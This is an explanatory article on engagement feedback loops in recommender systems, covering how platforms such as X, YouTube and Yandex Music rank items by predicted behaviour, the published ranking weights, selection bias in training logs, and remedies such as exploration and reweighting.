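# Engagement feedback loops in recommender systems: how ranking by predicted behaviour reinforces itself whatever the content

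## What an engagement feedback loop is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, songs, posts or goods for sale, for each user. The user sees them as a feed, a playlist or a row of suggestions. Arvind Narayanan (2023) traces the first widely known recommender system to Amazon in the late 1990s in his essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Netflix followed in 2000, and social media platforms in the 2010s. These systems help users deal with overload. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

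Most recommender systems choose what to show by predicting behaviour. The platform logs what each user does with each item, and acts such as watching, clicking, liking, replying, sharing and coming back are usually called "engagement". Disengagement includes skipping an item, closing the app, returning less often and leaving for good. A statistical model uses the log to estimate how a user will respond to an item they have not yet seen, and this estimate is the user's predicted preference. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write the model as a scoring function *s*(*u*, *i*, *c*), which gives the expected value of recommending item *i* to user *u* in context *c*, such as the time of day or the device. The software scores a large set of candidate items and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top.

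The items a user then sees, out of everything available, are the user's exposure. The feedback loop begins here, because people can respond only to what they see, and their responses go into the log used for the next predictions. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, a loop exists to the extent that a recommender "feeds on user interaction with its own output". *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides the loop into collection (from users to data), learning (from data to model) and serving (from model back to users).

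### One turn of the loop

A user of a short-video app has never shown much interest in cooking. When she opens the app, the software narrows the library to a few hundred videos, scores them and starts playing the highest-scoring ones. She swipes away a football clip after two seconds and a comedian after five, then watches all forty seconds of a video of someone folding dumplings.

In the production system that *RECAP* (2026) describes, a play counts as an "effective view" if it lasts more than 7 seconds or reaches the end. A video that appears in the feed without an effective view counts as a negative. By that rule, her log gains two negatives and one positive. It doesn't record the reason for any of them. The entry would be the same whether she was hungry or had put the phone down to answer the door.

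The next time she requests recommendations, her history includes the dumpling video, so the model gives higher scores to videos that people with similar histories went on to watch, such as noodle-pulling, knife-sharpening and a tour of a night market. She watches some of these, partly because they are in front of her. She doesn't see the gardening videos that have dropped in the ranking, so they can't produce positive training examples. Within a few evenings, her log is full of cooking videos. The platform also retrains the model on her log and everyone else's, which changes its predictions for other people with similar histories.

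Narayanan calculates that someone who uses TikTok for an hour a day over four years, spending 20 seconds on each video they watch and skipping half of those they are shown, generates more than half a million of these records. With so many records, behaviour soon matters more than age, sex or location for prediction.

The log does not show whether she has come to like cooking more than she did before, because a lifelong but undetected taste for cooking could produce the same record as a new one. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), using a classification by Pagan and colleagues, distinguishes a model loop, in which the system retrains on items it selected, from an individual loop, in which users change their preferences in response to the recommendations. Much of the disagreement about recommender systems is about which of these loops is operating, and to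 what extent.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

The loop runs at several speeds at once, and all of them appear in one recent system. Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, uses a model called SONA to choose tracks for a stream on smart speakers that starts without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the system keeps a live profile of each listener's events from the last 72 hours, up to a thousand, and combines it with a longer history at each request. A skip can therefore change what plays next without any change to the model.

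The model changes more slowly. The servers that run it load a fresh version every 10 minutes, and the median delay between a listener's action and a live model trained on it is 45 minutes. Many platforms take longer. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a typical pipeline that fetches a user's recent activity in real time but updates the model once a day, because the model predicts total watch time over a set window, which is unknown until the window closes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a scheme that makes small adjustments within the hour, synchronises fully every hour, and retrains completely over days or weeks.

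The slowest feedback loop involves the company's choice between versions of the software. Yandex gave SONA to 15% of users for seven days, kept another 15% on the older system, and compared the two groups, a method called an A/B test. The number of active users, the primary measure, rose by 4.53%, and total listening time rose by 6.30%. Although people make the decision, this is still a feedback loop because users' behaviour under each version determines which version everyone gets.

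This outer loop can override changes to the ranking inside it. Narayanan describes how Facebook trained models in early 2021 to recognise posts that surveyed users had judged "bad for the world", so that it could rank them lower. The first model suppressed objectionable posts, but it also led people to open the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one instead. A company can thus add a goal other than engagement to its ranking and still lose most of its effect when it compares versions by how much people use the app.

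### What the claim is

The central claim about engagement feedback loops is that a system optimising for predicted behaviour scores better by choosing items that keep people engaged, whatever the items are about. YouTube, for example, has optimised for expected watch time since 2012. A video that the user ignores contributes zero, and one that the user abandons after a minute contributes a minute. X ranks its feed by a weighted combination of several predicted user actions, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, the company's public description of its code. Both objectives are content-blind in the sense that neither includes a term for an item's subject, truth or viewpoint.

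Let *w*(*u*, *i*) be the time that user *u* would spend on video *i*, and let *v*(*i*) be +1 or −1 according to which side of some dispute the video takes. Suppose every *v*(*i*) is flipped, so that each video argues the opposite case, while every *w*(*u*, *i*) stays the same. Any given ranking would then produce the same watch time as before, so a system that ranks by watch time, once trained on the flipped library, would have no basis for changing the order.

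The condition "hold every *w* fixed" matters because real people respond to viewpoint. If people watch one side's videos for longer, those videos will rise in the ranking. A content-blind objective therefore does not guarantee a content-neutral outcome, meaning one in which no subject or viewpoint gains or loses exposure.

A system can have a content-blind objective and still use information about content. In SONA, a separate model encodes the first 90 seconds of each track's audio together with its title, artists and tags, and the system uses this information to predict listening behaviour. Matrix factorisation, the method that dominated the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that began in 2006, uses only past ratings. It gives each user a list of numbers *p*<sub>*u*</sub> and each film a list *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, and predicts the user's response by multiplying the lists entry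 by entry and adding up the products. Narayanan points out that, with enough ratings, the method recovers something like genres, as numbered dimensions without names. A system can therefore sort people by taste or politics without having labels for either.

Actual platforms also make exceptions. According to Narayanan, Facebook's designers meant their system to be neutral towards all content except posts that break or skirt the rules, and the company has kept adding to the list of things it demotes. The claim is about the core of the ranking, to which platforms add these exceptions.

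The content that ranking by engagement favours depends on which behaviour the platform counts, so "engagement" is not a synonym for outrage. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, notes that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and that platforms which maximise watching time, such as YouTube, therefore tend to recommend milder material.

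### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Three better-known ideas concern the kind of content people end up with. Eli Pariser, who popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011, described it as "a unique universe of information for each of us". Later writers usually mean a feed from which personalisation has removed much of what the user would otherwise have seen. Cass Sunstein brought the idea of an echo chamber into discussion of the internet in 2001. De Pasquale and colleagues describe it as an environment where users meet only beliefs or opinions aligned with their own. "Rabbit hole" has been a metaphor for solitary online investigation since at least the mid-1990s. In arguments about recommender systems, it now tends to mean a series of suggestions that leads a user step by step to narrower or more extreme material.

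Researchers have had trouble testing these ideas because they measure different things. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects examples. One study of filter bubbles measured the average political slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. Another measured what share of the news sites people visited over four weeks had a slant opposed to their own. The first study measured exposure and the second measured behaviour, so they could give opposite answers and both be right.

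An engagement loop can run without producing any of the three. The dumpling viewer may well stay longer with a feed that mixes cooking, chess and comedy than with one that offers only dumplings, and platforms vary their feeds partly because they are unsure what a user wants at a given moment. The three can also occur without an engagement loop. Stray and colleagues mention the "educational" curricula that extremist organisations use for recruitment, which lead a recruit down a rabbit hole without changing in response to anything the recruit does. Evidence that most people's feeds are politically mixed would therefore count against filter bubbles but not against the claim about engagement.

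### What is engaged with, what is shown, what is thought

Stray and colleagues propose replacing the older terms with three variables: what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think (their beliefs, preferences and emotions). Three causal links connect these in a loop. Engagement affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what users think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. The algorithm determines only the first link. The other two depend on human psychology and the rest of a person's life, so the loop cannot strengthen indefinitely, because people have limited time and are also influenced by friends.

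In 2023 they concluded that each link probably exists in some form, but that its effects vary with the setting and may be small. For the first link, they cite studies in which automated accounts watched one type of video on YouTube or TikTok and were then shown more of it. Such accounts watch more persistently than people do, so these studies can overstate the effect. Evidence for the second link came mostly from studies of advertising and television, where average effects on opinion are small. Larger effects on a few people, or from years of repetition, would be hard to detect in those studies. The third link also looked weak on average, and strong partisans read a fair amount from the other side.

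When Stray and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured the whole loop with real users, and the only study they knew of that covered every side of it was a simulation. Findings on separate links can't be combined if the studies measure different things, as when one records exposure as political slant and another records thought as mood. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing one property, such as how extreme a video is, expressing all three variables in terms of it, and running an experiment on each link with real users for perhaps six months. Later modelling work includes *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (2025). Later sections examine each link in turn.

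The scheme is stricter in one respect than the engagement claim needs, because Stray and colleagues hold that the phenomenon is of interest only if what people think changes. That requirement is reasonable if the worry is radicalisation. But a system that gets better at finding what a person already likes can take up more of their evening without changing any of their beliefs, and someone worried about time spent has reason to care about that.

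### Effect, incentive and intention

People who say that a platform "is designed to keep you hooked" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. One is that the system has an effect, meaning that it causes people to use the platform more. On its third-quarter earnings call, Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time spent on Facebook and 10% more on Threads. Yandex's test is also evidence of an effect, and it is strong evidence because the test assigned listeners to versions at random. It shows that one ranking held listeners better than another over a week, but not how much of the gain came from the feedback loop.

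There is an incentive to increase use when the system's score rises with use, whatever causes the increase. Reading the objective is enough to establish this, before anyone has measured an effect. *Recommender Systems* warns that a strategy that blindly targets engagement creates perverse incentives of this kind and may induce compulsive behaviour, because compulsive use counts towards the target like any other use.

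Software has no intentions, but its results can look malicious. Narayanan's example is online advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus, which are almost certainly the product of optimising for clicks. So few people click on any advertisement that the software counts one click per thousand viewers as a success, and it does not account for the viewers who recoil.

Litigation over social media has mostly been about intention. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports on a deposition that jurors in New Mexico watched in March 2026, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed that time spent had once been a major goal, said that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017, and denied trying to make its products addictive. In a separate trial in Los Angeles, a plaintiff's lawyer showed internal "milestones" that had daily Instagram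 use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, and Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's reading of them (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*). Even if his account is entirely right, Meta may still have an incentive to keep people using its products, depending on what the newer metrics count. A company that picks its software by the number of active users, as Yandex did, still favours the version that fewer people leave.

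## How predicted behaviour becomes a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the software that ranks its feed, so its ranking is easier to follow step by step than any other large platform's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes X's first release, in March 2023, as the first by a very large platform at that level of detail. X updated that code in 2025 and published a rewritten system in January 2026. It has revised the new system many times since, most substantially in May and August.

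### Gathering candidates

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software has to select from millions of posts. Running a large model on all of them would take too long, so faster methods first collect a pool of candidates. The pool has two main sources, according to X (2026). Thunder, a store of recent posts, returns posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the machine-learning part of the system, searches everyone else's posts.

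Phoenix searches by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. One neural network, the "user tower", turns a user's details and engagement history into a vector. Another, the "candidate tower", turns each post into a vector of the same length. As in matrix factorisation, Phoenix measures how well two vectors fit by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. If a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1, −0.3) and a post's is (0.8, 0, 0.1), the score is 0.72 + 0 − 0.03 = 0.69. A post with the vector (−0.2, 0.7, 0.5) scores −0.26, so the search would not select it. Real vectors are much longer. Those in the small demonstration model that X released in May have 256 numbers.

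JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, found that the user's vector combines recent interactions with a lasting representation of the user. A change in a user's behaviour can therefore change which posts enter the pool, before ranking begins.

The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The process starts with a few thousand candidates, and JOPR found that the ranking keeps 50, of which the user gets 35.

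### Predicting each action

X makes these predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. The adapted model processes the user's past likes, replies, shares and other actions together with a candidate post, and estimates the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions.

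X's description lists fifteen actions: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photo, sharing, dwelling (pausing on the post), following the author, choosing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. The running code has more. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May release, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in August, some of them quantities, such as how many seconds a user will spend on a post.

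According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), Twitter's 2023 model used several thousand inputs about the user, author, post and past engagement. X reports that it has since removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, so the transformer learns what matters from the engagement history.

The model scores each candidate without reference to the other candidates. X built it this way so that a post's score would not depend on which posts were in the same batch. X can then reuse scores, and a user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool. But the model can't lower a post's score when the feed already has four similar posts, so any variety has to come from a later step.

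### Adding the predictions up

The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

Score = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub> × *P*(action *k*)

Actions such as liking and replying have positive weights, while blocking, muting, reporting and choosing "not interested" have negative weights. Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply, 0.5 for dwelling and −50 for a report, and two posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed. Each cell below gives the probability of an action, followed by its contribution to the post's score.

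| Post | Like | Reply | Dwell | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.001 → −0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.002 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0 → 0 | 0.37 |

Post A ranks above post B, with a score of 0.45 to 0.37, although the user is twice as likely to like post B. As with the flipped video library, reversing either post's viewpoint would not change the scores if the probabilities stayed the same.

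Changing the weights can reorder the feed. If the company halves the reply weight to 5, A's score falls to 0.35 and B's to 0.36, so B goes first. The posts and predictions are the same, but posts that start conversations now rank lower relative to posts that people enjoy without replying. If political arguments draw more replies than photographs of dogs, the company has also shifted exposure from politics to dogs, whether or not anyone there was thinking about either subject.

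Adding the predictions together also lets a higher chance of one response make up for a lower chance of another. With these weights, an extra 0.01 of reply probability offsets a loss of 0.10 in like probability. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it helps posts that people share quickly without much thought. In a simulation calibrated to posts about the 2024 US election, they found that changing the weights did little to narrow the exposure gap between tweets linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sites, and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap significantly. Their users were simulated, so the result only describes how the formula behaves under their assumptions, but it suggests that the form of the formula can matter as much as its weights.

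### The weights X has published

The January 2026 release left out the weights, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted at the time. X added them in August. Antipov (2026) lists many of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, gives several values from around the end of November in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

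The 2023 figures come from a file that accompanied Twitter's first release. Li and Gao report the weights for likes, retweets and replies, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* adds the weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, cites the same file for the negative weights. In 2023, a single category of negative feedback covered "not interested", blocking and muting, which are now predicted separately.

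| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Around end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (shared) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −74 (shared) | −31.2 | −31.2 |
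| Mute the author | −74 (shared) | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

A dash means these sources give no figure. Weights also change within a single release. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the value in the table. He wrote within days of the release, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions that Twitter soon updated the file, which probably explains the difference.

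Only the ratios between weights affect the order the sum produces, since doubling every weight doubles every score. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will do something, and the formula doesn't count likes or reports that a post has already received. The August figures led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Such a rare action would have almost no influence without a very large weight. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.012.

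A large weight on an action is weak evidence of how much a company values it, because some of the weight's size reflects how rarely people take that action.

A company can learn that its formula favours something it would rather not promote, as X did with its reply weight. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, because angry replies led the system to show more of them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes the post, in which he described a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts. JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, rather than multiplying it by 15, when two people follow each other and the post is an original. Bier said that the change had greatly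 reduced ragebait, but Engadget's writer had not noticed a difference.

### After the sum

The system then adjusts the score in several steps, which JOPR traced in order. If the predicted negatives outweigh the positives, the system compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, which places the post below every other post. The system may also lift one little-seen post by a small author to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, so that X can learn how people respond to it.

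When several posts come from one author, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones less, but never below 25%. The system also multiplies the score by 0.75 if a post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. In the worked example, post A would drop from 0.45 to about 0.34 if it came from a stranger, and post B, from a friend, would rank above it. Finally, the system accepts somewhat lower scores to choose posts that are less similar to one another.

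These adjustments can change the order that the predictions alone would produce without necessarily reducing engagement. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that a more varied feed typically helps keep users engaged in the longer term.

### Where content enters

None of the fifteen predicted actions refers to what a post is about. The system around them does, in several places.

The clearest example is safety filtering, which X applies more strictly to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. X labels posts for problems including spam, malicious links, sexual material, graphic violence, abuse, incitement to hatred and breaches of its civic integrity rules. JOPR counted 26 checks that X skips when the viewer follows the author, so a post can reach followers but never be recommended to anyone else. X appears to reason that a filter tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch some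 innocent posts, and that hiding those does more harm when the user has chosen to follow the author.

Other software sorts posts by subject. The May release included Grox, a set of classifiers that detect spam, assign posts to categories and help to enforce X's policies. Users also influence which subjects they see when they mute a word or follow a topic. The August code also filters by subject for legal reasons, keeping certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections.

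A post's content can affect its final position at the last step, when X adds advertisements. X divides the ranked posts into those it considers safe for brands and those it does not, and places advertisements only among the safe ones. It may move ordinary posts to do this.

None of these changes the sum itself, but X's newer labels for "bait" may. Since November the public code has included labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, "predicted replies are not counted" when the system ranks the post. If so, a classifier can remove a term from a post's score because of the post's wording. Mick could not confirm that X has switched this on, because one setting is missing from the public code.

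The least visible way for a post's content to affect its ranking is through the vectors, which can come to encode subject or politics without labels, as matrix factorisation does with film genres. A model predicts a football fan's behaviour better if its vectors encode whether a post is about football, so training adjusts them to do so.

Removing the hand-written features therefore simplified the code but did not make the ranking neutral across subjects. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in January 2026 that biases once visible in the code are now inside the trained model, which has learned what draws attention. He also claimed that this favours right-wing extremist content and conspiracy theories. The release could not settle that claim because it did not include the model X actually runs. Measurements of real feeds, covered in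 a later section, can settle it.

### What outsiders still cannot check

Anyone can now redo X's addition, but they can't obtain the probabilities that go into it. The August release includes the design of Phoenix but leaves out the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code. The guide also lists as missing the instructions given to Grox, some of the safety rules, the advertising auction and the way X assembles a user's action history. Several thresholds for severity appear as 9.99, a placeholder.

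Bekavac and Mayer found a similar pattern in the older code, as X updated it in 2025. The code has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and worked backwards, tracing each decision to whatever produced it. At 13 points they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. They graded each component from fully inspectable to visible in name only, and the ones that decide how to filter and rank posts got the two worst grades. The release also contained leftover 2023 code that the current system never used, which a careless reader could mistake for part of the live system.

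Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. The published formula is good evidence of what kind of objective X has and roughly how much each prediction counts, but finding out which real posts gain from it requires observing feeds or running experiments.

### From clicks to watch time to mixtures

Early ranking systems predicted fewer things, often clicks, which are plentiful and easy to record. But users click before they have seen the item, so ranking by clicks rewards a promising title or picture. Suppose 10% of people who are shown one YouTube video click on it and watch for an average of 30 seconds, while 4% click on another and watch for an average of five minutes. Ranking by clicks favours the first video, even though it produces an average of only 3 seconds of viewing each time YouTube shows it, compared with 12 seconds for the second.

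When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, according to *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice-president of engineering. YouTube kept the change because it considered time spent watching a better sign of value than a click.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, explains how such a system can work. An ordinary click model estimates the odds of a click, which are the number of showings that led to a click divided by the number that didn't. The engineers instead weighted each click by the number of seconds the user then watched. With *N* showings, *k* clicks and watch times *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, the model's odds become Σ*T*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*N* − *k*). When clicks are rare, this is close to Σ*T*<sub>*i*</sub> / *N*, the average watch time per showing.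 For the longer-watched video above, 1,000 showings give 40 clicks and 12,000 seconds of viewing, so the odds are 12,000 / 960 = 12.5, close to the true average of 12.

The switch to watch time shifted exposure from videos with misleading titles to videos that held people's attention, though neither target is defined in terms of titles or any other content. Watch time also has weaknesses, since it favours whatever fills time, and platforms moved on to mixtures of targets, such as X's sum. YouTube added predictions of how users would rate videos in surveys. In 2018, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change gave more weight to comments and other exchanges between people.

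### Why revenue ties the weights to time spent

Most large social platforms earn their money from advertising. If a platform shows one advertisement for every ten posts, someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day sees 20 advertisements, and someone who stops at 100 sees 10. Messing, writing about Twitter, describes the reasoning that engaging posts at the start of a visit keep people logged in, that people who stay see more advertisements, and that their behaviour gives the company more data for choosing which ones to show. Subscription services don't earn more for each extra minute of use, but someone who has stopped using a service has little reason to keep paying for it.

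X's formula gives little direct weight to time spent on a post. JOPR found that each predicted second had a weight of 0.004 in August, so 125 predicted seconds would add as much as a like predicted with certainty. A separate prediction of whether the user would pause had a weight of zero.

Time can still shape the weights indirectly. *Engagement Weight Calculator* suggests that Twitter gave replies a large weight in 2023 because reading and writing them takes time, and because people come back to see whether anyone has answered. That is an outsider's interpretation, and replies would also need a larger weight because they are rare. But a company doesn't need to know why replies matter if it chooses its weights by A/B test and keeps the set under which people return more often or stay longer. Messing reports that Twitter had historically used its experiments platform to decide which changes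 to release. If time or return visits count heavily in such decisions, repeated testing will shift the weights to favour them, even if the formula itself gives time almost no weight.

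## How the system learns from choices it has shaped

The probabilities in a formula like X's come from a model trained on earlier feeds. The training log records how people responded to the items the system showed them, but not how they would have responded to anything else. Because the system chose items it predicted people would respond to, the log gives a skewed picture of what they like, a problem statisticians call selection bias. Random samples of the library would have largely avoided this, because the missing responses would then resemble the recorded ones on average.

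In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) explain that systems usually combine the records from every round of recommendations and fit one model to them, as if the rounds were independent. They are independent only if the recommendations are random. Otherwise, what people see in March depends on what they did in February, and the model's estimates of their preferences are biased. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

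The bias also affects comparisons between systems. Researchers often hide part of a log and test which system predicts it best. But if the platform was using system A at the time, people were mostly choosing among A's suggestions, so systems that resemble A do well on the test whether or not users would prefer them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives the example of MovieLens, a film site that bases its recommendations on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Many researchers test new systems on its public data, which probably favours systems that work the same way.

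People who leave a platform also disappear from its log. Suppose an app has 50 heavy users who watch for 60 minutes a day and 50 light users who watch for 20, an average of 40. The company changes the feed, and 30 of the light users leave. The average rises to about 49 minutes among the remaining 70 people, although total viewing falls from 4,000 minutes a day to 3,400. The next model then learns mainly from people who liked or at least tolerated the new feed. The company could detect the loss by counting active users, as Yandex did, but not by studying only the responses of those who stayed.

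### A wrong estimate that stays wrong

Suppose a user would finish 30% of football clips and 35% of cooking clips. The system starts by showing ten of each, and by chance the user finishes four football clips and two cooking clips. The system therefore estimates the rates at 40% for football and 20% for cooking. Because the true rates are so close, showing ten clips of each would put football ahead about 32% of the time.

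If the system always shows whatever has the highest estimate, it now shows only football. After 90 more clips, of which the user finishes about 27, the football estimate has fallen to 31 out of 100, close to the truth. The cooking estimate is still two out of ten, because the system has shown no more cooking. The football estimate would have to drop below 20% before the system showed cooking again. That could happen after eleven clips at the earliest, if the user abandoned all of them, which has about a 2% chance. Over 1,000 clips, the user finishes about 300 when they could have finished 350.

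In this example, the system overestimated football and kept showing it, which produced the data that corrected the error. It also underestimated cooking, but because it stopped showing cooking, it collected no data that could correct that error. A system that always picks the apparent best therefore tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. The remaining error doesn't appear in the log, because the system now tests only its predictions for football, which are accurate.

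The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to learn how the user responds. Suppose the system shows a cooking clip one time in twenty, regardless of its estimates. After 600 more clips, it has shown 30 of cooking, and the user has finished ten or eleven of them on average. Including the original two out of ten, the estimate for cooking is now about 31%, compared with about 30% for football, so the system switches to cooking. The switch may happen earlier or later by chance.

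If the low estimate was right and the user would finish only 20% of cooking clips, exploring with those 30 clips would lead to about three fewer finished clips. That is a reason to explore sparingly, as X does when it lifts a single little-seen post to around fifteenth place.

Real systems combine data across users rather than keeping a separate tally for each user and subject, so data from similar users who like cooking could correct this user's estimate. But this can also spread mistakes. Krauth and colleagues imagine one viewer who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend a drama to both, and both rate it highly. It then recommends more dramas, gets more high ratings, and treats the two viewers as having the same taste. Recommending one science fiction film to both would have revealed the difference.

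### Reweighting the log

Another remedy corrects the data the system already has. It gives each response a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the system would show that item to that user, so responses from people who were unlikely to see the item count for more.

Suppose an app has 1,000 users. Half are keen cooks, who would finish a certain cooking clip 60% of the time. The other half would finish it 10% of the time, so the true rate across all users is 35%. The system predicts fairly well which users are cooks. It shows the clip to each cook with probability 0.9 and to each other user with probability 0.1.

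| Group | Users | Chance of exposure | Saw the clip | Finished it | Finished ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen cooks | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 270 | 300 |
| Others | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 500 | 275 | 350 |

In the raw log, 275 of 500 viewers (55%) finished the clip. After reweighting, the count is 350 of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 35%.

Krauth and colleagues apply this idea to a system that retrains repeatedly. Their method uses the probability that a user is shown an item, given the system's estimates of users' preferences just before it made the recommendation. In their model, past behaviour affects later recommendations only through those estimates, so adjusting for them is enough to break the loop. In their simulations, the method improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

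Reweighting can't supply responses that the system never collected. If the system never shows the clip outside the group of cooks, the method would have to divide by a probability of zero for everyone else. A ranking that always picks the highest scores gives all other items a probability of zero, so reweighting depends on exploration. Krauth and colleagues partly solve this problem for services that never recommend the same film twice to one person. The probability of a second recommendation is zero, but they use the viewer's earlier response in place of the missing one. This works only if the viewer would respond the same way later, and it doesn't help with a film that never had a chance of reaching that viewer.

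Very small probabilities of exposure also make the estimate unreliable. If each of the 500 people who aren't cooks had a 0.01 chance of seeing the clip, about five of them would see it. Each one who finished it would count as 100 people, which would move the estimate for the whole app by ten percentage points.

Krauth and colleagues' correction also assumes that recommending one item does not change how a user rates the others in the same round. That assumption may not hold in a feed, where someone may skip a fourth cooking video just because they have watched three. Changes in taste also cause difficulty, although the method can handle them if the model includes time. A platform can't calculate any of these weights unless it knows how likely it was to show each item, which is one reason Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to log details of the recommender alongside users' behaviour.

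### What simulations show

Chaney and colleagues ran an early simulation of what happens when a whole community uses a system that learns from its own recommendations. Each community had 100 users whose tastes never changed, and ten new items arrived in every round. In each round, every user picked one item they had not picked before, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was in their list. The tenth item got about 16% of the weight of the first.

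The simulation compared four ordinary recommendation methods, including popularity and matrix factorisation, with two benchmarks, a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true preferences. In one setup, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, and the system then trained once and made recommendations for another 50 rounds. In the other, the system began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. *T-RECS (2021)*, which describes a toolkit for such simulations, uses the same two setups to isolate the effect of training on data that earlier recommendations influenced.

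To measure how alike people's behaviour became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the system. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If two people each picked 20 items and five are the same, the overlap is 5 out of 35, or 14%. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared the measured overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

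When the system trained once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above the ideal level in every system except the random one, and kept growing without making users better off. Users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to have the most excess overlap. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data both reduced the overlap and made users better off.

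The simulation shows that a loop can make people behave more alike without changing what anyone likes. It is less clear how much of this came from retraining, because the two versions of the system also started with different amounts of data from before any recommendations. The one that trained once had 50 rounds, while the one that retrained had ten.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, built a more realistic simulation from two sets of real records, the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people across 1,448 items and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm across 9,254 artists. The paradox in the title, found in some earlier research, is that recommendations lead each person to consume more varied things while concentrating the group's total consumption on fewer of them.

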